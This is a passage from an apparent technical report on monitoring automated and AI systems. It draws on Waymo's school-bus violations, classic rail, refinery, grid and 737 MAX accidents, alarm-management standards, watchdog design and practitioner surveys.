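The Atlanta figures come from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). If the count starts in May, at least one Atlanta case probably came before the August release, and the recalled defect cannot explain it. Waymo's figure of 12 is therefore the number of citations the company attributes to one cause, while the districts' 25 is closer to the number of documented incidents. Neither figure includes unrecorded passes. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

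Most reports, including Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), give 17 November as the date of the fix, but the filing shows that this was the last day of a rollout that began on 5 November. The district told NHTSA about five violations in November that came after Waymo said it had updated the software. Its letter is dated 20 November, so some of those cars may still have been running the old version. The twentieth citation is harder to attribute to the old software, unless the citation took a couple of weeks to reach Waymo.

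The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA had estimated 2,000 when it opened the investigation, and its November 2026 query covers 2,895, perhaps because Waymo had retired some vehicles since the recall. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) gives 2,895 as the size of the original recall, which does not match the filing.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

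On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the last car received the new software, an empty Waymo passed another school bus in Austin. The preliminary account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a westbound school bus was stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before the agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus and the car behind followed, without a crash.

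In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice. In answers published by Senator Markey's office, the driverless truck company Aurora says its remote assistance specialists do not operate the trucks, but add human context when a truck sends a request.

The monitor detects the software's own uncertainty and refers the decision to a person. Detection worked on East Oltorf Street, where the car stopped, stayed put and sent the right question. The person gave the wrong answer, which caused the car to leave a safe state. In a Simplex design, the fallback is the part that engineers trust, but on this occasion the fallback was a person who was less reliable than the software.

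The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent said no, and the remedy would depend on the reason. The picture may have been poor, the agent may have been in a hurry, or the agent may have inferred from other cars driving past that the signals were off.

If the agent wrongly answers "no", the car drives past children, which is much worse than annoying some drivers by waiting behind a parked bus after a wrong "yes". A cautious design would therefore make "no" harder to return, for instance by requiring a second agent to confirm it, although that helps less if both agents use the same blurred image.

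This kind of check also works only when the software registers uncertainty. According to the recall filing, in the autumn violations the software classified the car as being in the way and moved it. The filing doesn't mention remote assistance. NHTSA has asked Waymo what part remote agents played and what criteria they use to let a car pass a stopped bus.

An agent's wrong answer can also distort the records. If Waymo's monitoring treated the agent's incorrect "no" as ground truth, the encounter on East Oltorf Street would have looked normal, because a car may legally pass a bus whose signals are off. The preliminary report does not say whether this happened, but it says the school district reported the event.

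### Violations after the remedy

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents known to the agency had happened after Waymo finished updating its cars. Bot Mutiny, a small news site that read the agency's document, adds in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that the total is hidden from the public. The query is an investigation, not a finding against the company.

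The violations evidently continued after the remedy, but knowing that "most" of the incidents came after it reveals little about whether it reduced them. The August software was in broad use for about nine weeks before the remedy was complete, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the query. The following comparisons assume that all the earlier incidents fall in those nine weeks and that the fleet met the same number of buses each week. If the remedy had no effect, 80% of the incidents would have come after it. If only 51% did, the weekly rate fell by about three-quarters. If 90% did, the rate more than doubled. All three percentages count as "most", and outsiders cannot tell which case occurred without the hidden total and the dates.

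Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The 12 citations in the filing came within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, Waymo would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and the query. Receiving none is hard to reconcile with a rate above one every seven weeks, provided that the buses' cameras, the police and the district were as active as before. A citation requires someone to record the pass and someone else to decide to act on it, so citations could also have stopped because enforcement dropped.

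Waymo's statement and NHTSA's can both be true if the later incidents were concentrated in the winter. The NTSB is investigating one from 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). The two may have different causes. The remedy changed how the software chooses between staying still and getting out of the way, which would not correct a remote agent's wrong answer.

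Waymo has also said it would welcome more discussion of how recalls should work for driverless software that companies can keep updating, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. The suggestion has some merit, because a recall assumes one defect and one repair, whereas software updates every few weeks may fix one cause of a violation and introduce another.

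### Whether it was a failure

Waymo judges the episode mainly by outcomes. Nobody was hit, and the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past the buses. The company reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. NPR notes that outside analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's general claim to be safer. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November software had also made the cars "better than human drivers" around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025).

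The Austin school district judges Waymo by whether its vehicles obey the law on passing stopped school buses, which makes no exception for a driver who breaks it less often than average. The district's letter called the passes illegal and dangerous, and described one in which a pupil had just crossed in front of the Waymo and was still in the road. NHTSA told Waymo that such behaviour may increase the risk of a crash or injury.

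The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the passes are safe. With 25 documented passes and no collision, the chance of a collision on each pass could still be as high as 11%, by the same statistics as for other rare events. The real chance is surely far lower, but the reason to believe this is knowledge of how the cars work, and the 25 passes add little to it. Waymo's overall crash record doesn't settle the question either, because it covers well over 100 million miles and would hardly change if the cars handled school buses badly.

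The comparison with human drivers deserves more weight. If people pass stopped buses more often than Waymos do, replacing human drivers with Waymos makes bus stops safer, even if Waymos sometimes pass stopped buses too. On East Oltorf Street, five human drivers broke the law during a single stop. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people pass stopped buses before deciding on the recall, but the filing gives no figures.

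However, "human driver" can mean several things, and Waymo has used at least two of those meanings. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, the subject of NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Waymo responded by citing a model in which a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, faster than its car did (Education Week, 2026). For school buses, it compared its cars with actual drivers, many of whom ignore the stop arm. A fully attentive driver who knows the law would have stayed behind the bus, so all 25 passes were failures by the Santa Monica standard.

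Human mistakes are also spread over many separate drivers, whereas Waymo's cars run the same software, and one release in August gave thousands of them the same fault within weeks. A fleet can therefore drive better than people on average and still be worse at one particular task for two months.

The legal rule is the more useful definition of failure for a monitor. Someone watching the video can usually tell whether the arm was out when the car moved, and can do so before anyone is hurt. The comparison with human drivers suits the slower decision of whether the fleet should be on the road at all.

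In November, the district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused. Koopman, the lead drafter of UL 4600, asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* what criteria a company should use for taking its cars off the road once it has proof that they are breaking traffic rules. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

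Waymo does sometimes narrow its ODD in response to safety problems. After trouble around construction zones in 2026, its Field Safety Committee limited freeway driving until engineers had found and dealt with the causes, according to a recall filing by Waymo (2026). The company started updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Pausing for school buses would have stopped service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, which may be why Waymo chose differently in that case. Avoiding only the streets with school bus stops at those times might have disrupted service less.

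### Tempe and San Francisco

Two earlier cases ended in injury or death, and in both the car's software had detected that something was wrong.

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept reclassifying her and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had also built in a one-second pause between detecting a hazard and braking, to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard. The system identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the pause used up one second of that, in which a car at about 40 mph travels 18 m. The safety driver, who was the remaining safeguard, had been looking at her phone.

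On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi's collision monitor correctly detected the collision, but the software misclassified it as a side impact and triggered the programmed response, which was to pull over to the edge of the road. The car dragged her about 20 feet. The safe response would have been to stay where it was. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

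### From cases to rates

Investigators can learn a great deal from one case. In Tempe, they found the one-second pause. The NTSB's account of one morning in Austin shows that a remote agent can undo a correct decision by the car. One documented pass after the remedy also disproves any claim that the problem is gone.

The cars' failure rate is harder to estimate. The documented passes are only those that somebody filmed or noticed, and people look harder after a story has been on television. The number of stopped school buses the cars met is also missing. The 25 passes counted by the districts would mean a failure rate of one in 200 if the fleet met 5,000 stopped buses, but one in 4,000 if it met 100,000. Miles driven are a poor substitute because a taxi can cover many of them at night without meeting a school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a school bus,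 which is the number needed for a comparison with human drivers.

The rate for human drivers has to come from the same streets as the rate for Waymos, because drivers are probably more likely to pass a stopped bus on a four-lane road like East Oltorf Street than on a quiet lane. Cameras on the buses could supply both rates if someone counted all the vehicles that stopped as well as those that passed, and judged human drivers and Waymos from the same pictures.

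Waymo could also check itself as suggested for railways, by having people review a random sample of its recorded encounters with stopped buses. If they found no violations in 3,000 encounters, the company could say with 95% confidence that its cars commit violations in fewer than one in 1,000. The sample would have to include encounters that a remote agent had already declared harmless.

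## Accident investigations in rail, power, process industry and aviation

American investigators have not yet explained the Waymo cases in Austin, but investigators in the US and abroad have completed reports on several accidents with older automatic systems. Four cases are useful here because an alarm was ignored in a collision on the Washington Metro, lost among other alarms in a refinery explosion in Wales, silent in the North American blackout of 2003 and missing in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. None of the systems used machine learning, so some of the lessons may not apply to learned models. In this section, "failure" means whatever the operator or manufacturer treated as a failure before the accident.

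### The train that disappeared at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station in Washington, killing nine people, including the moving train's operator. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) found that the automatic control system was no longer detecting the stopped train. The system therefore sent a 55 mph speed command to the train behind, and was still sending it at impact.

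The Metro detects trains with track circuits. A transmitter at one end of a stretch of track sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. As long as the signal arrives, a relay stays up and the system treats the track as empty. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay drops. The design is meant to be fail-safe, because a dead transmitter or a broken wire also makes the relay drop and stops approaching trains. At Fort Totten, the transmitter's electronics produced an unwanted oscillation that leaked through the metal equipment rack into the receiver. The receiver accepted it as the normal signal, so the relay stayed up with a train on the track.

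The circuit began failing to detect trains on 17 June, when a crew replaced a component and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. That was within the permitted range, but it made the false signal strong enough to keep the relay energised. Over the next five days the circuit missed almost every train. Most briefly lost their speed commands, coasted onto the next circuit and carried on. No operator reported a problem because short losses were common in heavy traffic. The train that was hit had entered the circuit at only about 25 mph because another train was ahead, and it stopped entirely within the faulty stretch.

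The control centre's software did raise alarms about such circuits. Each week it raised about 5,000 for circuits that reported a train when there was none, and about 3,000 for circuits that seemed to have missed one. That is about one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits caused most of them. The Metro had classed these alarms as minor, so the software deleted any that nobody had acknowledged within 60 seconds. The NTSB concluded that the number of alarms would have desensitised the controllers, who could not have been expected to anticipate the collision.

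Another feature removed false trains from the controllers' screens. Faulty circuits created more than 1,000 of these "ghost" trains a week, so the software deleted a train's image without an alarm if all signs of the train disappeared for 30 seconds. This filter could not distinguish a ghost train from a real one that the circuits had lost.

In practice, the Metro's maintenance staff gave priority to faults that stopped trains from moving. One supervisor told the investigators, "The mentality now is move trains." A circuit that let trains through without detecting them caused no delay, and one that was "bobbing", or flickering between occupied and empty with no train there, was only a nuisance by that standard. The Fort Totten circuit had also been bobbing, and the control centre opened a work order for the problem on 17 June. Nobody acted on it before the accident, although staff completed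 48 other work orders in that time.

### A test at the wrong end of the circuit

The Metro already had a test that would have found the fault. In 2005, two trains near Rosslyn station nearly hit stopped trains that a circuit had failed to detect. Their operators braked by hand and stopped, by their own estimates, about 50 and 20 feet short. Engineers then discovered that a circuit could detect a train at either end and still miss one in the middle. The Metro issued a bulletin telling technicians to lay a shunt in the middle of the circuit as well as near the transmitter. A shunt is a 0.06-ohm connection between the rails that imitates a train's wheels.

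The investigators interviewed six technicians and supervisors, and none of them knew of this bulletin. Soon after the component was changed at Fort Totten, a maintenance crew laid one shunt ten feet inside the transmitter end. The circuit detected it, and the crew took this as proof that the circuit was safe. When investigators repeated the test after the collision, the circuit again detected a shunt at the transmitter end, but missed one in the middle.

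In 2005 the engineers had also written a program to find lost trains in old records. A four-car train cannot clear a circuit within three seconds of entering the next one, so the program looked for circuits that reported "empty" sooner than that, which had probably lost a train that was still there. The engineers ran the program weekly at first, then handed it to the maintenance department and advised staff to analyse one three-hour peak period a month. The NTSB found no records of these monthly checks. Even if staff had made them, a monthly check had only about a one in six chance of falling within the five days when the Fort Totten circuit was missing trains. The Rosslyn circuit's records showed intermittent losses back to 1988, the earliest year with data.

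After the accident, the Metro began running the program twice a day on the previous 24 hours of data. By mid-2010, the Metro was also testing a version that e-mailed an engineer within minutes. The NTSB had by then recommended removing every circuit module of the affected type.

The three-second rule depends on how trains move, so it would work just as well if a camera and a learned model detected the trains. The shunt test is harder to adapt, because a shunt in three places can stand in for nearly any train, whereas a picture of one cracked rail shows only whether a model still recognises that picture. Testing a crack detector only on clear, well-lit cracks has the same weakness as the Fort Totten crew's test at the transmitter end.

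### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators tried to keep one unit running, and about five hours later it exploded. A valve on the outlet of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open, so the operators kept feeding in liquid that had no way out. The excess went through relief valves into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and filled a drum meant to catch small amounts of liquid. A corroded pipe downstream of the drum broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. Nobody died, but 26 people had minor injuries.

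In the last eleven minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took 30 seconds to read and deal with, an operator handling half of them would have needed more than an hour. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says in its summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, and a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed.

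The alarm system's definition of failure was a single measurement crossing its limit. The more useful sign was that more liquid was entering the unit than leaving it, which the same check as the reservoir balance described earlier would detect. Cutting the number of alarms to ten would not have corrected the faulty valve indicator, but a balance display might have led the operators to doubt it.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), in its summary of the accident, recommends that plants write down the response each alarm requires and keep the total number of alarms to what an operator can handle. It also recommends critical high-level alarms on flare drums and prompt removal of the liquid, which deals with the hazard directly.

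### What alarm standards ask for

EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 now guide most of this work in the process industries. EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of British industrial equipment users, first published in 1999. ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation, first published in 2009. Both treat an alarm as a request for action. Under ISA-18.2, an event that needs no timely response from the operator should not be an alarm, although the system can still log it.

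Engineers who follow ISA-18.2 review every proposed alarm in a process called rationalisation. They record what could cause the alarm, what the operator should do, how long the operator has to do it and what happens if nobody responds, then use this information to set the alarm's priority. The standard also covers testing, changes to alarms, and regular measurement of the alarm system's performance.

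The best-known targets are for the number of alarms that one operator receives:

| Situation | Usual target or limit |
|---|---|
| Normal operation, long-term average | About one alarm per ten minutes; about two is the most that is manageable |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | Fewer than ten alarms is manageable; more than 100 is excessive |
| Alarm flood | More than ten alarms in ten minutes |
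| Mix of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

At Milford Haven, each operator's share was about 125 alarms per ten minutes, which is clearly excessive. The rate in the Fort Totten case is less clearly so. The Metro's 8,000 weekly track-circuit alarms come to about eight per ten minutes across three control consoles, or fewer than three per console if the alarms were evenly spread. That is only slightly above the manageable rate, although the consoles also showed other alarms. The rate alone therefore doesn't explain why controllers would have ignored the track-circuit alarms. The larger problem was that hardly any of them required controllers to act.

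Evidence that these standards prevent accidents is mostly indirect. Accident reports show that overloaded operators miss things. A plant can readily show that rationalisation has reduced its alarm count, but that count is the standard's own target, and a plant could also reach it by deleting alarms that matter. Accidents are too rare to settle the question quickly. Suppose an ordinary plant has a serious accident once in 50 years, and good alarm management halves that rate. A study would have to follow 100 ordinary plants and 100 with good alarm management for ten years to expect 20 accidents in the first group and 10 in the second. Even if alarm management had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The plants that adopt the standards first are probably also better run in other ways, which would make the standards look more effective than they are.

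The limit on alarm rates applies to AI monitors almost unchanged, because it depends on how many alarms a person can answer. The requirement for a defined response is harder to meet. A control-room operator who is told that a picture is "out-of-distribution" (OOD) still doesn't know what to do, so under ISA-18.2 the message would not qualify as an alarm unless the railway had decided on a response, such as filming the stretch again. Many monitor outputs would be better sent straight to a fallback or a log. No person could usefully answer alarms from a live camera at the rate of the OOD monitor in the runway test.

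Reducing the number of alarms is also risky. False alarms are often the easiest to remove with a filter, but the filter can remove real alarms too, as the Metro's ghost-train rule shows. Anyone who adds such a filter to an AI monitor should test it on known failures and count how many it removes.

### The alarms that stopped without notice

On 14 August 2003, the program that raised alarms about the Ohio utility FirstEnergy's power network stopped working, and nothing on the operators' screens showed that it had. By the evening, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

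The alarm program hung while it was processing an event, because of a software bug that took its maker months to find. According to BTW Media, which draws on the official investigation, this happened at about 14:14, and the network was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05. The main events were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm and logging program stops |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that briefly tripped; FirstEnergy's operators see no alarm for it |
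| 14:41 | The main server that runs the alarm program fails, and the backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | First high-voltage line sags into a tree and trips |
| 15:08 | Computer staff finish restarting the servers, but the alarm program still does not work |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Second and third lines trip |
| 15:42 | Operators tell the computer staff that the alarms are not working properly |
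| 16:05 | A further line trips, and the outage spreads out of control |

FirstEnergy's computer staff defined failure as a server being down. The servers paged them automatically, and the staff considered the problem fixed after the restart, without asking the control room whether the alarms were working again. The operators saw no alarms and assumed the network was healthy. Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reports that the operators did not know three lines were out and took no action that might have contained the outage.

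The backup server did not help because it took over the hung alarm program along with everything else. This was a common-cause failure, which can also occur when a guard shares a sensor with the AI.

The regional grid operator, in Indiana, used a program that ran automatically every five minutes and combined measurements from the whole network to check whether the network could survive the loss of another line. Around midday an analyst turned off the automatic runs to correct an error and forgot to turn them back on, which left the operator without a reliable check for most of the afternoon. An alarm triggered by ten minutes without a valid result would have caught this as well.

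The importance of the alarm failure is disputed. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, which then wrote the industry's voluntary reliability rules, declined to list the failed alarm processor as a cause. It blamed the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, including those responsible for trimming trees. The Los Angeles Times reports the official finding that FirstEnergy could still have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. NERC seems right about responsibility, since someone chose to run a control room with no check on its alarms. But operators are unlikely to cut off a city's power if they think nothing is wrong, so the alarm failure removed their main reason to act.

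### Monitoring the monitor

The usual protection against a monitor failing silently is a heartbeat, a short message the monitor sends at regular intervals. A separate program called a watchdog raises an alarm if the messages stop. In IEC 61508 terms, the alarm turns a dangerous undetected failure into a detected one.

Waiting for several missed messages in a row reduces false alarms. If messages come every T seconds, each has a chance p of getting lost, and the watchdog waits for k losses in a row, then

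$$\text{average time between false alarms} \approx \frac{T}{p^{k}}$$

If a monitor sends a message every ten seconds and one in 1,000 is lost, a watchdog that acts on a single loss gives a false alarm about every three hours. If it waits for two losses in a row, it gives one about every 116 days, and if it waits for three, about every 300 years. Even when it waits for three, it detects a dead monitor in about 30 seconds, whereas FirstEnergy's operators took 88 minutes to report theirs. The false-alarm figures assume that losses are independent. A network fault can block many messages at once, but real alarms might not get through then either, so the operator would want to know.

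A heartbeat signal must depend on the function it is meant to check. FirstEnergy's main server kept running for 27 minutes after the alarm program hung, so a heartbeat from the server would have looked normal throughout. A better check sends a test alarm along the same route as a real one every minute and confirms that it reaches the operator's display.

Another option is to watch for unusual silence. If a network normally produces 20 alarms an hour, arriving independently, the chance of none in half an hour is about one in 22,000. This needs no change to the monitor, but it works poorly if alarms are rare.

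At Fort Totten, an oscillation imitated the signal in the rails that indicated an empty track. A heartbeat message can mislead in a similar way, because a stuck program can easily keep repeating "still running". It is safer for the watchdog to send a new test input each time and check the response. For an AI monitor, the input can be a picture it should reject, such as a black or heavily blurred frame. A correct response shows that the monitor is running and can still reject that picture, but not that it would catch a missed crack.

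This lesson applies almost completely to learned models, because the monitor around one is ordinary software and can hang like any other. The watchdog can fail too, but it is a few lines of code that engineers can test by stopping the monitor on purpose. They can also build the operator's display to turn red unless fresh messages keep arriving, so that the operator can see when the watchdog has failed.

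The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) recommended first that reliability rules be mandatory and carry substantial penalties. Congress provided for such rules in 2005. A rule in force since 2018 requires American transmission operators to have a monitor that tells control-room staff when the alarm processor has failed, a protection FirstEnergy lacked in 2003.

### The pilot as the fallback

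The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose when it was too high. MCAS used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In each accident, the sensor in use gave false high readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

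Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category that allows an event about once in 100,000 flight hours. Certification rules allow a "catastrophic" event no more than about once in a billion hours and forbid designs in which a single fault can cause it. The milder classification meant Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor.

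The classification rested on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and begin to counter it within about four seconds. A congressional inquiry later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

A small change in this assumption greatly changes the estimated crash rate. Suppose a sensor fault sets off MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours and one crew in ten responds too late to save the aircraft (invented figures). These failures would then cause one crash per million flight hours, 1,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic event.

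The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined the assumptions behind Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX. A false angle-of-attack reading triggers MCAS, shakes the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and sets off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. According to Air101 (2019), which relays a Reuters report, an investigator said that Boeing's simulator tests had not included all the alerts that this fault would produce. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) adds that the aviation regulator's guidance permitted such assumptions but was unclear about how to account for several alerts at once.

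Koenig and Krisher, in *Safety board*, report Boeing's position that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure. The Indonesian aircraft's previous flight gives this some support, because the crew met the same fault and stopped MCAS by switching off the electric trim, as the procedure requires. But they had a third pilot in the cockpit to help, whereas Boeing and the regulator had assumed that any two pilots would respond promptly. The NTSB found that the crews in the two accidents had not reacted as assumed, and said that its recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions.

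### The sensor-disagreement alert

The MAX was supposed to have a monitor for this fault, an alert called AOA DISAGREE that would appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than ten degrees for more than ten seconds. The sensors on the Indonesian aircraft differed by about 21 degrees, but a software mistake had tied the alert to an optional cockpit gauge. The alert therefore didn't work on aircraft bought without the gauge, which made up about four-fifths of the fleet and included the Indonesian aircraft.

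Boeing discovered in 2017 that the alert was missing and decided that this did not affect safety, because pilots did not need the alert to fly the aircraft. It planned to correct the mistake in a 2020 software update and told the regulator only after the first crash.

Boeing's argument about the pilots was reasonable, because the alert would have been one more message among many and would not have mentioned MCAS, which was not in the pilots' manuals. But Indonesia's investigators found that the alert could have helped the mechanics, who tried to repair the aircraft after the earlier flight without knowing that a sensor was reading wrongly. If the alert had appeared, the crew could have reported it, and the mechanics would have had a reason to check the sensor before the next flight. Boeing had judged the alert by whether pilots could act on it within seconds, and had overlooked its use in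 overnight maintenance.

The MAX began returning to service in late 2020 with a revised MCAS that compared both sensors and stayed off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS could activate only once for each high reading, and the disagreement alert worked on every aircraft. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Changes in Aircraft Design Assessments* (2019) describes seven recommendations that would make designers evaluate how pilots respond to multiple alerts.

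Comparing two sensors would not reveal a crack that a learned model misses in a clear picture. The assumption about pilots applies more directly to AI, since the fallback for many AI tools is a person, as with Waymo's remote agents. If a tunnel's safety case says that an operator will check an AI alarm within 20 seconds, the tunnel's owner can test that claim in a simulator while every other alarm that a fire would set off is also active. In service, the share of alarms that take longer than 20 seconds to check can become a safety performance indicator, which the owner can measure without knowing whether the AI was right.

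## What practitioners and operators report

A tunnel owner who wants staff to check every AI alarm within 20 seconds must decide who sets that limit and who acts if staff keep missing it. Accident investigators usually study such decisions only after something has gone wrong. Surveys, workshops and interviews also cover organisations that have never had an accident, but they depend on what people notice, remember and are willing to report. In this section, "failure" means any problem a respondent mentioned, such as a wrong or slow output.

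### The NIST workshops

In April and May 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three online workshops on monitoring AI systems in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines participants' statements with a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 federal staff, another 26 outside experts, and the largest 157 people, many of them academics. These figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from the hosts' notes. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme.

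The report concentrates on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of AI too, but probably few workshop attendees run systems such as crack detectors. In the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI, and they could choose more than one role. The report's list of federal bodies includes the Department of Homeland Security but not the departments of Transportation or Energy.

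The report's charts count statements and papers, so they are a poor guide to how often things fail. For example, a fairly small share of the statements concerned operational monitoring, which checks whether the service stays available. This may be because outages are rare, because ordinary software tools already handle them well, or because few of the people who keep servers running took part.

### Answers, baselines and logs

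Attendees complained that they lack good ground truth. According to one reviewed paper, correct answers in live use are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", which is a reason to develop monitors that need only a few of them.

They also asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. An organisation needs a baseline before it can set these thresholds. For example, a railway might buy a detector in summer on the supplier's claim that it finds 95% of cracks, then measure 88% in January. The detector may have got worse, winter may be harder, or the detector may never have reached 95% on this railway's track. An acceptance test on that track would have shown whether it ever did.

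Attendees also worried about detecting drift. One asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Another asked what happens to drift monitoring when engineers intervene more often. Frequent updates can hide drift because each new version tends to become the reference for the next. If a detector loses half a percentage point of recall with every monthly update, an alarm that compares each version with the previous one and allows a loss of 2 points will never go off, even though the detector loses 6 points in a year. Also comparing each version with the original acceptance test would trigger the alarm in the fifth month.

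Logs are often scattered across several systems. To investigate a missed crack, a railway may need the image from the train, the model version from the supplier, the alert from the defect register and the inspector's finding from a maintenance database. A train at 120 km/h travels 67 m in two seconds, so if the clocks in two of these systems differ by that much, the railway can match an alert to the wrong piece of rail.

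### Ten interviews about safety-critical software

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, held ten interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with people whose work is closer to transport. The interviewees' companies included a car manufacturer, a developer of automated driving and a supplier of telecommunication networks, and two interviewees were academics. The researchers identified 17 difficulties from the transcripts.

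Five interviewees had trouble defining what a monitor should measure and where its limits should lie. A functional safety manager said of one popular signal, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?" Safety engineers normally answer that question by listing the ways each component can fail and tracing the consequences through the system. Four interviewees could not do this because they saw only the model's inputs and outputs. One of them said that if the car behaved wrongly, the team couldn't tell whether classification, planning or execution was at fault.

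Monitoring also has drawbacks inside a car. The monitor has to share a small computer with other software, and it must not delay any task with a deadline. One interviewee added that a second check lowers the number of objects the system correctly reports, and accepted this as good for safety but bad for overall performance. This is similar to the loss of availability in the runway test.

Another interviewee disliked that safety now depended on the monitor instead of the model, and wanted it to depend on both. Engineers who use the Simplex architecture choose this reliance on the monitor deliberately, and they can defend it when the monitor enforces a physical limit, such as a braking distance. The objection is stronger when the monitor has to judge whether a camera model has missed a pedestrian, because the monitor may be no better at this than the model.

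Five interviewees found little help in safety standards. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, covers failure rates for hardware, but for software it specifies a development process instead. The interviews took place before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification on AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024, so part of this complaint may be out of date.

Ten interviewees are too few to show how common a difficulty is across an industry. *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022), a master's thesis by two members of the same team, appears to use the same ten interviews, so it adds detail but doesn't confirm the findings independently.

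### What people can and cannot report about themselves

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. They recruited 63 through social media, mostly by direct message, and 28 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. About a third lived in Pakistan, two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, and more had experience in education than in any other field. The survey therefore describes machine learning in general more than infrastructure.

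Of these practitioners, 77% said they monitor their systems. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues cite, found that most models in use have no monitoring. Both results can be right because the first counts practitioners and the second counts models. For example, someone who monitors one of their five models is included in the first figure but adds four unmonitored models to the second. People who care about monitoring are also more likely to answer questions about it.

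The answers about problems are harder to interpret:

| Share of all respondents | Had met problems in use | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor their systems | 58% | 19% |
| Do not monitor | 10% | 11% |

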